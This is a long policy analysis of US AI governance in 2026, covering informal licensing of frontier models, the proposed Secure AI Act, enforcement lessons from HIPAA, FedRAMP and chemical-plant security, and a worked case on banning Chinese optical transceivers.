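Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October. Conner had argued the case in more detail in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On this view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The action against Anthropic also serves as an implicit threat to every other developer.

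The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but people with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted when Trump signed the order that it would create an involuntary approval system. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* raises the possibility of "jawboning", in which officials threaten sanctions to get an agreement they have no clear power to impose.

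One way to test the claim is to estimate what refusing would cost a developer. Suppose a new model will earn $20 million a day. Waiting 12 days for approval, as OpenAI did, would cost $240 million. A 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's would cost $380 million in sales, and perhaps another $820 million if customers left for a rival, for a total of $1.2 billion. The developer would then do better to wait if it thought releasing without approval carried more than a 20% chance of a forced withdrawal (240 / 1,200). That threshold could be lower if the developer could sell to trusted partners while it waited, as OpenAI did.

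In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and vice chair of the White House's AI task force, made the threat explicit. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. If he meant it, the framework is no longer voluntary for a company that could lose its best model by refusing to cooperate.

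The executive order's promise not to create a license does little to prevent this, because it limits only what officials can do under one section of the order, and Commerce acted under export law. Just Security points out that a permit system without a basis in statute would quickly fail in court. That is probably true of a formal system, but a request gives a developer less to challenge in court, and the developer may prefer losing 12 days to spending a year suing the government.

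Still, "licensing" isn't quite the right word. A normal license has published conditions, an application procedure and a way to appeal, and it gives its holder some assurance that it can go ahead. Anthropic lost access to its models after releasing them, which was more like a product recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. Two cases in one summer are good evidence that the government can stop a release when it wants to, and that developers know it, but they don't establish that every covered model now needs approval.

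Outsiders can't check much more than that, because the framework is secret. The administration finished it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for key documents, it declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have a good reason to hide the tests themselves, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers. They could still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it.

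### The government's position

The administration denies that it is licensing models and prefers what Trump calls "self-policing". On September 29, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations of their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31.

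Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws that already apply. In The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael promised a public list of the laws that cover AI developers and warned that, without a framework people trusted, "535 legislators" could write a regulation that killed the industry.

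Acting first and legislating later can be reasonable. In the spring, officials faced a model with new hacking abilities and had no law for that situation, while export controls were available at once. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But urgency is a better defense of officials' actions in June than of the threat Michael made in October, because by then they could have asked Congress for a clear power.

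### Mandatory tests and voluntary repairs

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced such a proposal in July. His Secure AI Act, published as the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A board within NIST would determine which abilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered, and developers would have to register those models.

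The bill would make testing mandatory but would not require developers to fix the flaws it finds. The NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions" against threats to the model and against foreign states' use of it for hacking, weapons or surveillance. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. A developer that had given the NSA access on time could release its model on day 22, even if the NSA had found a serious flaw or had not finished testing.

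Whether voluntary repairs are enough depends on who the flaw would harm. Suppose the NSA finds a weakness that costs $30 million to fix. If fixing it would save the developer $40 million in expected losses, telling the developer about it is enough. If fixing it would save the developer $10 million and other people $90 million, the developer has no financial reason to act. Warner's bill would therefore help more with flaws that developers don't know about than with flaws that mainly harm other people.

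The penalty is also oddly designed. A developer that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, which a company earning $20 million a day would make in about seven minutes. It could avoid the fine if it withdrew the model and gave the NSA access within seven days of a warning. Withdrawal would cost far more than the minimum fine, so some developers might prefer to pay. The bill doesn't specify how long the model would have to stay withdrawn.

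A larger gap is that neither the bill nor the June order requires developers to protect model weights from theft. Both deal instead with what a model can do once people use it. The NIST board would recommend security measures and ways to assess the risk from employees, but developers could ignore them. The access requirement would not cover a model that a company kept for its own researchers, even though a spy might want that model more than any on the market. If developers had to give the NSA copies of their weights, one breach there could expose several companies' best models.

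King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate. That improves the chances of a similar bill in 2027, but supporters would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

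Congress could also consider a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Leading AI companies have suggested the idea, and King & Spalding cites reports that the treasury secretary has discussed it with them. The body would resemble RAND's industry certification, but it would differ if Congress copied the whole FINRA model, because most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA and a federal agency supervises it. Without compulsory membership, an AI body would lose its power over any developer willing to leave.

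### Matching the instrument to the findings

Officials can choose an instrument based on four findings. Severity and external harm indicate whether the rule should be binding. The state of the standards determines whether officials can order specific repairs or only demand information and tests. Urgency determines whether a firm may keep operating while officials decide.

| Severity | External harm | Usable standard? | Urgent? | Instrument | Example |
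|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | Yes or no | No | Guidance and free advice | Short outages that customers notice |
| High | Small | Yes | No | Industry certification | Long outages at a site whose customers can switch |
| High | Mostly to the government as a customer | Yes | No | Contract condition | A model that handles police records |
| High | Large | No | No | Duty to report and submit to tests; voluntary repairs for now | Hidden backdoors in a model |
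| High | Large | Yes | No | Duty to secure | Multifactor authentication for staff who can reach frontier weights |
| High | Large | Yes | Yes | License requirement | Chips bound for a data center that may serve a restricted company |
| High | Large | No | Yes | Temporary stop order with an expiry date and a right to go to court | A released model that a hostile state is about to misuse |

One threat can call for several instruments. To address theft of model weights, a government could make reporting and multifactor authentication compulsory now, but keep limits on how fast data can leave a site as guidance until a standard exists.

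The stop order needs the most safeguards, because officials can always claim that a threat is urgent. Suppose a model is worth $20 million a day to its developer and users, and its misuse would do $10 billion of harm. Stopping it for 19 days costs $380 million, which is worthwhile if the pause lowers the chance of that harm by at least 3.8 percentage points. Stopping it for 90 days costs $1.8 billion, so the pause would have to lower the chance by at least 18 points. If the order expired after three weeks, officials would have to present stronger evidence to extend it.

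## Enforcing the rules and revising the tiers

A binding rule achieves little if nobody checks whether firms follow it, or if breaking it costs less than complying. Mitch and colleagues found that American security regimes leave more gaps when the regulator lacks legal power, expert staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or effective penalties. Their hypothetical law for AI developers includes all five, and its details show where enforcement could go wrong.

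### Reports, inspections and test attacks

Under this law, a developer would have to report a serious incident, such as unauthorized access or data theft, within 72 hours of discovering it. Every quarter, it would also report lesser events, such as failed intrusions, and how quickly it detects and responds to them. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare what they saw with the developer's security plan. Government specialists could attack the developer's systems to find weaknesses. Employees could report violations in confidence, and the law would forbid retaliation against them.

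The 72 hours start at discovery, so a developer that never notices a theft never has to report it. A careful developer can also look worse than a careless one. Suppose ten intruders get into each of two developers' networks, and the first developer detects and reports nine of them while the second detects and reports two. A regulator that inspects wherever reports are most frequent will visit the first developer, although the second needs inspection more. Unannounced test attacks can correct this. If government specialists break in ten times and the developer reports only two intrusions, its low count suggests poor detection.

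### Fines and repairs

A developer that failed an audit would first get a repair plan, with deadlines such as 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. It would face fines if it didn't make the repairs.

| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report; missing documents | $100,000 to $500,000 for each infraction |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core protections in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
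| Critical | Security failures throughout the company; willful negligence | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem |

The developer in the Gordon–Loeb example saves $94 million by spending less on security than would be best for everyone. The fine for a critical violation would exceed that after 17 days. But Mitch and colleagues would also cap a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%, which comes to less than $94 million for any developer with revenue below $4.7 billion. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing, and a developer with $1 billion in revenue would reach its $20 million cap after two days, after which further delay would not add to its fines.

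The EU's data protection law avoids the start-up problem by setting its maximum fine at 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. The regulator in the hypothetical law could also halt a developer's training runs, and the cap on fines doesn't apply to that sanction.

Letting developers make repairs before they face a fine also gives them a reason to wait. A developer could put off an expensive safeguard until an inspector noticed it was missing, then install it before the deadline and avoid the fine. Officials could call this willful negligence, but they would have to prove it. On the other hand, firms may hide their weaknesses from an inspector who fines them for every fault. In *Chemical Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, chemical companies said they used to discuss weaknesses candidly with officials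 because they did not fear punishment. A reasonable compromise would be to forgive faults that a company reports itself and fine it for serious ones that inspectors find.

Fines for late reports need to be set more carefully. If news of a theft would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, a $500,000 fine gives the developer little reason to report it. Concealing a theft of model weights should therefore count as a critical violation.

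### Too few investigators

The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rules that protect Americans' medical records under HIPAA, a 1996 law. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators at the office fell from 130 to 91, while the number of complaints it received each year rose from 11,426 to 46,401, or from 88 per investigator to 510. Some of the complaints were about civil rights instead of medical records, but reports of large data breaches also rose, from 2 to 721. The office gave these figures in its reply to the HHS Office of Inspector General's report *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024).

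Its audits were also narrow. In 2016 and 2017 the office audited 207 organizations by reviewing their documents, and checked at most 8 of 180 requirements. None of these concerned physical or technical protections, so a hospital with an unlocked server room could have passed. The office found serious problems at more than 70 organizations but opened further reviews of only three. By June 2024 it had not begun any more audits because it lacked money.

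The HHS Office for Civil Rights argued that it could not compel repairs, because the law lets an organization pay a fine instead. The HHS Office of Inspector General replied that an organization must still comply after paying. If the Office for Civil Rights is right, organizations can pay the fine and remain insecure. A law for AI developers could prevent this dispute by stating that a developer must make repairs even after paying a fine, and by letting the regulator ask a court to order them. The Office for Civil Rights has asked Congress for the power to seek such court orders.

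The office is still small, with 116 full-time staff across all roles in 2026, according to the HIPAA Journal. In July, HHS (2026) announced the office's 21st enforcement action over ransomware, in which hackers lock up an organization's data and demand payment. That is very few beside the 721 large breaches reported in 2023 alone, even though not every large breach involves ransomware. The shortage of investigators doesn't prove that weak enforcement caused the breaches, since hackers might have attacked hospitals more often anyway.

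An AI regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Suppose it had 40 inspectors, about as many people as the Commerce Department's AI testing center could afford, and a full audit took ten of them eight weeks. They could do 24 audits a year, enough to audit a dozen developers twice. If the law also covered 1,000 data centers, the same staff would need more than 40 years to audit each one once.

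### Certificates that prove little

Regulators with few inspectors often rely on private assessors. The payment card industry requires shops that handle card data to pass regular scans by approved companies. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scans by building an online shop with 35 known security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner should be able to check for. They hired six scanning services charging from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

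Shops buy their own scans, so a strict scanning company may lose customers to a lenient one. The AI companies that signed the White House accord will also hire their own auditors. A government could choose the auditors itself, or test them as Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners, by planting flaws and checking which auditors find them.

Federal agencies must use cloud services authorized through a security review called FedRAMP. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies were also using services without authorization, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. Mitch and colleagues blame delays in the review process. GAO did hear complaints about delays, including from a provider that waited several months for news of its application. But it said the unauthorized use occurred because the White House budget office had not monitored agencies well enough,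 and because some agencies had special needs or had bought the services before FedRAMP existed.

If delay is the main cause, the remedy is more reviewers and a deadline for decisions, but faster reviews won't help much if agencies are ignoring the rule because nobody checks. The problem may be shrinking, since GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found 15 agencies that didn't always use the program, including one with 90 unauthorized services. The later count leaves out the Defense Department, so the two counts aren't fully comparable.

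### What happened when the chemical rules lapsed

The federal program for securing chemical plants lost its legal authority on July 28, 2023. By then, it had not revised its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. The House had voted 409–1 to renew the program for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left town, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023).

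The program had covered about 3,200 high-risk plants, out of some 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals. CISA, which ran it, can no longer inspect these plants, order repairs or collect the information it used to identify high-risk plants. Owners now decide how much security they need.

Officials and companies told GAO that the most serious loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. The program was vetting about 500,000 people when it ended and had identified 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 for each person identified. That is cheap if even one of them would have attacked a plant, though being on the list doesn't prove that someone planned to. Companies can't do the vetting themselves because they have no access to the list. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find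 a way to offer voluntary vetting, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed, partly because the old legal framework no longer exists.

Voluntary help filled some of the gap at first. Soon after the expiry, Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors had moved to a voluntary program. CISA then expanded its free services for plants. But job cuts in 2025 reduced its active chemical-security staff from 214 to 52, and it stopped most of its on-site assessments. Some companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

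CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security at the plants. GAO tried to examine the program's old inspection and enforcement records but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. If Congress restored the program, CISA would have to hire new experts and work out again which plants are dangerous.

### Small firms

Enforcement can be expensive for the firms that comply. Cloud providers told GAO that FedRAMP authorization cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, and one small business put its cost at $3 million. These estimates are hard to compare because the small business included labor and system upgrades, while another provider reported about $367,000 for its outside assessor alone.

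Governments and industries have tried to make compliance easier. The Defense Department offers small contractors free counseling and training, and HHS gives medical practices templates and an interactive tool for assessing their risks. The card industry does not require on-site audits of shops with fewer than a million transactions a year. Most online shops are small, so they rely instead on questionnaires they fill in themselves and the scans that Rahaman and colleagues found unreliable.

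Lighter duties make sense for an AI company that has little worth stealing. A ten-person start-up with a frontier model is different, because its small size doesn't reduce the harm from a theft. Suppose better security would cost the start-up $20 million, save it $5 million in expected losses and save other people $100 million. A $15 million subsidy would cover the start-up's shortfall and still leave everyone else $85 million better off. The government could also provide some of this help itself, since the NSA and CISA already test defense contractors' systems for free.

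### Finding out whether a rule works

Mitch and colleagues could not tell from public data which regimes produce the best security, so their high rating for government-enforced standards is a prediction. Regulators often lack this information too. The HHS Office of Inspector General told the Office for Civil Rights to define measures of whether its audits improved security. The Office for Civil Rights planned to survey the organizations it had audited, but the answers would mainly reflect what those organizations were willing to admit.

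Counting thefts won't reliably show whether a rule worked either. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, and a new rule cuts this to 5%. The chance of a year without thefts rises from 35% to 60%, so such a year would be weak evidence that the rule worked. Undetected thefts would make the count even less useful.

Test attacks provide much more data. If specialists succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts before the rule and 20 of 100 similar attempts after it, the drop would probably not be due to luck. The specialists might still be much less capable than a top intelligence service, so the results would be better evidence about ordinary attackers. If a rule covers hundreds of data centers, a government could also choose half of the centers at random to start a year early, then compare the two groups.

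### Moving a threat or firm to another tier

The first version of a rule will rest partly on guesses, so it should include a revision schedule. How often to revise depends on how fast the subject changes. If the compute needed to train a model to a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a FLOP threshold could be off by a factor of just under three after one year and eight after two. Rules about fences and doors can be revised less often.

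Some changes can't wait for a scheduled review, so officials should also decide in advance which events will trigger an early one. The table gives examples.

| Trigger | Example | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A spy steals weights through a weakness that several developers share | Those developers move to a stricter tier until they fix it |
| Poor voluntary uptake | Fewer than eight of the ten leading developers adopt a recommended measure within 18 months | The measure becomes a duty |
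| New capability | Tests show that a small model can break into well-defended networks | The model moves up, however few FLOPs its training took |
| New standard | NIST publishes a reliable way to check for tampering | Developers must meet the standard as well as report incidents |
| Fading danger | Anyone can download an equally capable model | The older model moves down |

Governments should investigate an incident before imposing stricter duties. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of a theft in a given year despite following the rules, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 40%. Moving every developer to a stricter tier after each theft would punish them for bad luck. Governments could also announce that voluntary rules will become binding if too few developers adopt them. Developers would then know what will happen if they hold back, although some might do so deliberately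 because they want a law that binds their rivals too.

The Defense Department moved to a stricter tier after the 2019 audit of contractors that had vouched for their own cybersecurity. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract. The department published the final rule in October 2024, five years after the audit. It might have acted sooner under a trigger that required outside assessments if, say, more than 10% of a sample of contractors failed.

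The model in the Gordon–Loeb example shows when a move down a tier may be justified. The best level of security spending for everyone was originally $190 million. Suppose that two years later, similar models are free to download, so a theft would cost the developer $100 million and other people a total of $100 million. The best level for everyone would fall to about $18 million. The developer would spend $10 million without any rule, and the extra $8 million would bring society a net benefit of only about $3 million. If enforcing the rule cost more than that, it would no longer be worth keeping for this model.

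Officials should want stronger evidence to move a developer down a tier than to move it up, because restoring a duty later won't recover weights stolen in the meantime. They could require two reviews in a row to support the move down, and keep the developer registered afterward. A register costs little and would spare the regulator from starting again with no information, as CISA would have to do with chemical plants.

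### Expiry and appeals

The chemical program also moved down, from binding rules to voluntary advice, but only because Congress missed a deadline. Expiry clauses force lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but they can also end a good rule by accident. If every renewal has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the rule's merits, a rule that needs renewing every two years has a 41% chance of lapsing at least once in ten years. For lasting duties, a law could instead require a published review by a fixed date and keep the duties in force until someone decides to change them. Expiry suits emergency orders better, since officials who want to keep a model off the market should have to justify the order again.

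Firms also need a way to challenge their tier without waiting for the next review. An agency can correct its own mistakes quickly, as the FCC did when it narrowed its inverter listing after 23 days, but a firm shouldn't have to depend on the agency doing so. An independent panel could hear the appeal and decide it by a set deadline.

Whether the duties should apply during the appeal depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If Tier 1 costs a developer $50 million a year more than Tier 2, wrongly keeping it in Tier 1 during a 60-day appeal costs it about $8 million, which is small compared with the harm from a stolen frontier model. If the government has stopped a model worth $20 million a day, a 60-day delay costs $1.2 billion, so a court or panel should hear that appeal within days.

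## A worked example on Chinese optical transceivers

Optical transceivers are small modules that connect a data center's equipment to fiber-optic cable. The FCC is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models, according to an August 4, 2026 Reuters story, which Business Standard ran as *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. Officials hoped to publish the ban and bring it into effect before the end of the year.

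Technology companies lobbied hard against the ban. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft urges Trump to rethink China AI component ban* (2026), a Reuters story of November 11, described a meeting at which Microsoft and others warned White House officials about supply problems. AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters story from a week later, reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had also attended, but that the ban was moving forward anyway. Part of the momentum came from spying allegations unrelated to transceivers. The administration could still shelve the plan. On December 1, 聯合新聞網's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese report, noted that the FCC had not yet formally listed the devices.

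### What a transceiver does

Copper wire works well inside a rack of computers, but fast electrical signals blur together over longer distances, so operators use fiber between racks. Quinn, who studied semiconductor physics and writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that a transceiver plugs into a switch, the device that directs traffic between computers, and connects it to the fiber. A signal processor in the transceiver cleans up the electrical signal from the switch, and a laser turns it into light. Another transceiver at the other end of the fiber turns the light back into an electrical signal.

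Each module also contains a microcontroller, a small processor that sets the laser, controls the signal processor and communicates with the switch. Operators can update its firmware, or built-in software, after installation. Most of the security dispute is about the microcontroller and its firmware.

Chinese optical modules are rarely made entirely in China from Chinese parts. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) reports that the leading Chinese makers buy signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers from American and Japanese suppliers. For American customers, the Chinese makers do much of the final assembly in Southeast Asia.

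According to FAI's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses nearly 18,500 optical transceivers, and a typical AI data center has millions.

### Testing the three alleged harms

Officials told Reuters that Chinese firms could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Quinn examined each claim in October and found only disruption plausible.

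**Stealing data.** Large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module, so a compromised module would receive only scrambled data. It would also have nowhere to send the data. Cignal AI, a firm that studies the optical market, points out that transceivers have no external management connection and no storage for the data passing through. An 800-gigabit module carries 100 gigabytes a second, so even if it had a spare megabyte of memory, traffic would fill it in ten millionths of a second.

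The encryption argument depends on whether operators encrypt their traffic. Microsoft says that it encrypts all traffic within and between its cloud regions by default, while Cignal AI says only that large operators specify encryption of the physical link "in many cases". If a site left some links unencrypted, its defense would be that the module lacks memory and a way to send data out. Those limits would still be a serious obstacle for a spy who wants to copy a terabyte of model weights.

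**Installing malware.** A switch reads information from the module's memory. If the switch's software had an exploitable bug, a malicious module could use it to take over the switch, which would be much worse than losing one link. Quinn found no documented case of this with transceivers. An operator could reduce the danger by fixing the switch software, whoever made the module.

**Disrupting service.** Evan Swarztrauber, a former FCC policy adviser who supports the ban, argues in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers* that compromised firmware could weaken or disable optical links. Quinn agrees that sabotage is possible, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware. In 2018 Bloomberg alleged that Chinese spies had put chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the Department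 of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them.

An FCC fact sheet from July warns that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute U.S. communications" but gives no example. The danger could still be real, because researchers have built a hidden trojan into a working chip that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss, so a careful saboteur might leave nothing for the public to find. Supporters also point to Huawei. CSIS's *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* cites a 2019 audit that found frequent flaws resembling backdoors in Huawei's firmware, and states that all Chinese technology companies are subject to Communist Party directives. This is some evidence that a Chinese supplier could be made to help, but weaker evidence about what a transceiver could do, because the flaws that worried the auditors allowed remote access.

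Without remote access, a saboteur would have to hide code in the module before delivery or in an update that the operator later installs. The code would also need a trigger. Quinn describes the FCC's concern as an altered circuit that starts to malfunction after a rare event, such as a spike in temperature. A trigger like that would probably set off modules in different buildings at different times, which would be a nuisance but would not suit an attack planned for a particular day. A coordinated attack would need something that reached many modules at once, such as an update.

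The disruption would last much longer if the operator lacked spare parts. Suppose two-thirds of the modules in a GB200 cluster are Chinese and all of them fail permanently. Technicians would have to replace about 12,300 modules. With enough spares, a team of 20 working around the clock in shifts would need a little over two days, at five minutes per module. But if the operator had only 1,000 spares and the failure had hit other sites too, the cluster could be down for months while operators competed for replacements.

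Swarztrauber also warns that in a major conflict, China could stop selling modules or refuse to support the ones already installed. Neither would require tampering, so encryption and firmware checks wouldn't prevent them.

### Would buyers switch unprompted?

Buyers have not moved away from Chinese suppliers so far. Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese companies supply nearly two-thirds of the world's transceivers by number and about 60% by revenue. TrendForce, another research firm, measures manufacturing capacity instead and puts the Chinese share at around 56%, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*.

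The largest supplier is Zhongji Innolight. According to Cignal AI, the company's share of revenue from optical components for data centers rose from 25% to 34% in the year to early 2026, and more than 60% of its business came from the largest US cloud companies. In June the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies, a label the company denies, according to Electronics360. Cignal AI's figures end before the listing, so they can't show whether the warning changed anyone's purchases.

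Swarztrauber attributes the purchases to American companies choosing, when left alone, short-term savings over independence from an adversary. Buyers may instead have had little choice, because other suppliers can't make enough modules, or they may have looked at the risk and found it small. Their purchases would look much the same in all three cases. Schuman (2026) reports in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* that the consultants who advise these buyers disagree too.

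Of the five questions for testing voluntary action, the hardest to answer here is who bears the harm. A cloud company has its own reasons to keep spares and buy from several suppliers, but much less reason to pay for the country's ability to keep working during a war. Much of the loss from a simultaneous failure or a wartime cutoff would fall on other people.

### The Huawei comparison

Supporters want to act before Chinese modules become as hard to remove as Huawei's telecom equipment did. Swarztrauber says the United States is still carrying out a $5 billion program to replace that equipment in rural networks. Cignal AI says American companies installed only about $150 million of it. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but if they do and both are right, replacement costs about 33 times the original price, which is a strong argument for acting early. Cignal AI, however, uses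 its figure to argue that a transceiver ban would be far more disruptive than the restrictions on Huawei, because it would affect roughly half of the world's manufacturing capacity.

The comparison also leaves out how much easier it is to unplug a transceiver than to rebuild a rural phone network. Dependence on the factories is harder to escape, because competitors can't build, equip and test new production lines in a few days. The optical parts could also become harder to replace if operators adopt newer designs that put them on the same board or package as the switch chip. Quinn notes that these designs are much more expensive to service, so a mistake in choosing the supplier would last longer.

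### Which sites need protection

Four senators have proposed a much narrower rule than the FCC's. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bill Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers* describes a September bill that would stop federal agencies from buying certain transceivers for national security systems. The bill names Innolight and its closest Chinese rival, Eoptolink, and covers modules that contain their software, firmware or parts. The ban would begin after five years, and agencies could get temporary waivers if they had no trusted alternative.

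This is enough if only the government's own sites matter. But Swarztrauber points out that the Department of War relies on commercial cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An agency that rents computing power doesn't buy the transceivers itself, so the bill might not cover the buildings where some of its work runs. A contract condition could cover those buildings without applying to every data center in the country.

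Sites that serve hospitals, banks or the armed forces are a clearer priority than frontier training sites, which can restart from a checkpoint. The exception is when a delay of weeks could make a country lose its lead.

The best argument for covering all sites is that they share the same few suppliers, so one bad update could stop many of them. This argument holds only if an attacker can reach many sites at once. An operator could make that much harder by installing each update at one site first and waiting a week before updating the rest.

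### Whose modules, and which models

The FCC could write its rule in several ways, and the choice affects the cost at least as much as the security.

Three of Reuters' sources said the agency would ban all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as it did with routers and inverters. Almost every supplier would need an exemption, because nobody is making transceivers in the United States "at any volume", according to an analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*. The wait for an exemption might be short. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies have received conditional approvals for other products, and that reviews now take 24 days on average. The required plan to move production to the United States could be a bigger obstacle than the wait.

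A list of named firms would spare allied suppliers from applying. It would also cover the modules Innolight makes in Thailand, which a rule based on Chinese manufacture would miss. That rule could also restrict Coherent, an American company that makes some of its products in China. The main weakness of a list is relabeling. Cignal AI asks what would happen if Cisco put its name on an Innolight module, or if Innolight sold one through TeraHop, the brand it uses outside China. The FCC's July rule on components should help, but inspectors would still have to trace who made each part.

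China hawks have wanted to name the companies for some time. A February commentary in Real Clear Defense (2026) urged the Pentagon to list such "Hidden Huaweis". Industry might oppose that too. 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, asked the FCC to focus on firms and products with clear links to foreign adversaries. According to Quinn, ITI's August filing opposed listing any foreign transceiver company.

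Officials could regulate the firmware instead of the suppliers. Operators would have to test modules before use and accept only updates with a valid digital signature, a code that shows who approved the update and that nobody has changed it since. The manufacturer's signature would not protect operators if the manufacturer were the threat, so an independent laboratory would also have to inspect and sign each update.

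Testing works better against some kinds of tampering than others. If someone had altered 1% of a shipment, a random sample of 300 modules would include at least one altered module about 95% of the time. The laboratory would still have to recognize it, and a chip with a dormant trojan might work normally throughout the test. Firmware requirements can't help if China stops selling modules.

A compromise under consideration would ban only Chinese modules that can carry 3.2 terabits a second. Manufacturers expect to increase production of these modules in 2028 and install them widely in 2029, so American companies would have time to expand. The speed threshold reflects the cost of a ban, not the risk of sabotage, since a saboteur could disable a slower module just as easily. A buyer could also replace one banned module with two 1.6-terabit modules, although this would require more switch ports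 and power.

| Rule | What it does best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all foreign-made models, with exemptions | Makes evasion through a new company name difficult | Domestic suppliers; models that already have approval |
| List of named firms | Follows a suspect company to other countries | Unlisted firms and disguised parts |
| Ban on 3.2-terabit Chinese modules | Gives other suppliers time to expand | Every slower module |
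| Duty to test and sign firmware | Keeps supplies flowing and covers every manufacturer | Well-hidden flaws in chips; a wartime cutoff |
| Senate bill | Protects the most sensitive federal systems | Most commercial data centers |

### What a switch would cost

Executives told White House officials that American companies could need up to a decade to comply, according to two people familiar with the matter. The companies have a reason to estimate high, and none of them commented to Reuters. The market analysts agree that a switch would be slow but don't support a figure as precise as ten years. Counterpoint Research says Western suppliers can't absorb the two largest Chinese companies' volume within 12 to 24 months, and Cignal AI expects the contract manufacturer Fabrinet to need "years".

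Growing demand makes the task harder. Lumentum, a US maker of lasers and modules, expects demand for optical chips to grow by as much as 85% a year until 2030. If demand for transceivers grew that fast, it would reach 3.4 times its present level in two years. Non-Chinese companies, which now make about a third of the world's modules, would then have to make roughly ten times as many to supply everyone. Supplying only the United States would take a smaller increase, but American cloud companies already buy a large share of the fastest modules.

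Supporters reply that a ban would bring investment. Swarztrauber lists expansions by Applied Optoelectronics and Coherent in Texas and by Lumentum in North Carolina. Coherent could also receive up to $50 million in federal money for a Texas plant that makes laser chips. Cignal AI thinks the main bottleneck is assembling and testing modules, so more laser chips would not be enough. It also doubts that manufacturers will invest heavily if Washington might reverse the rule six months later.

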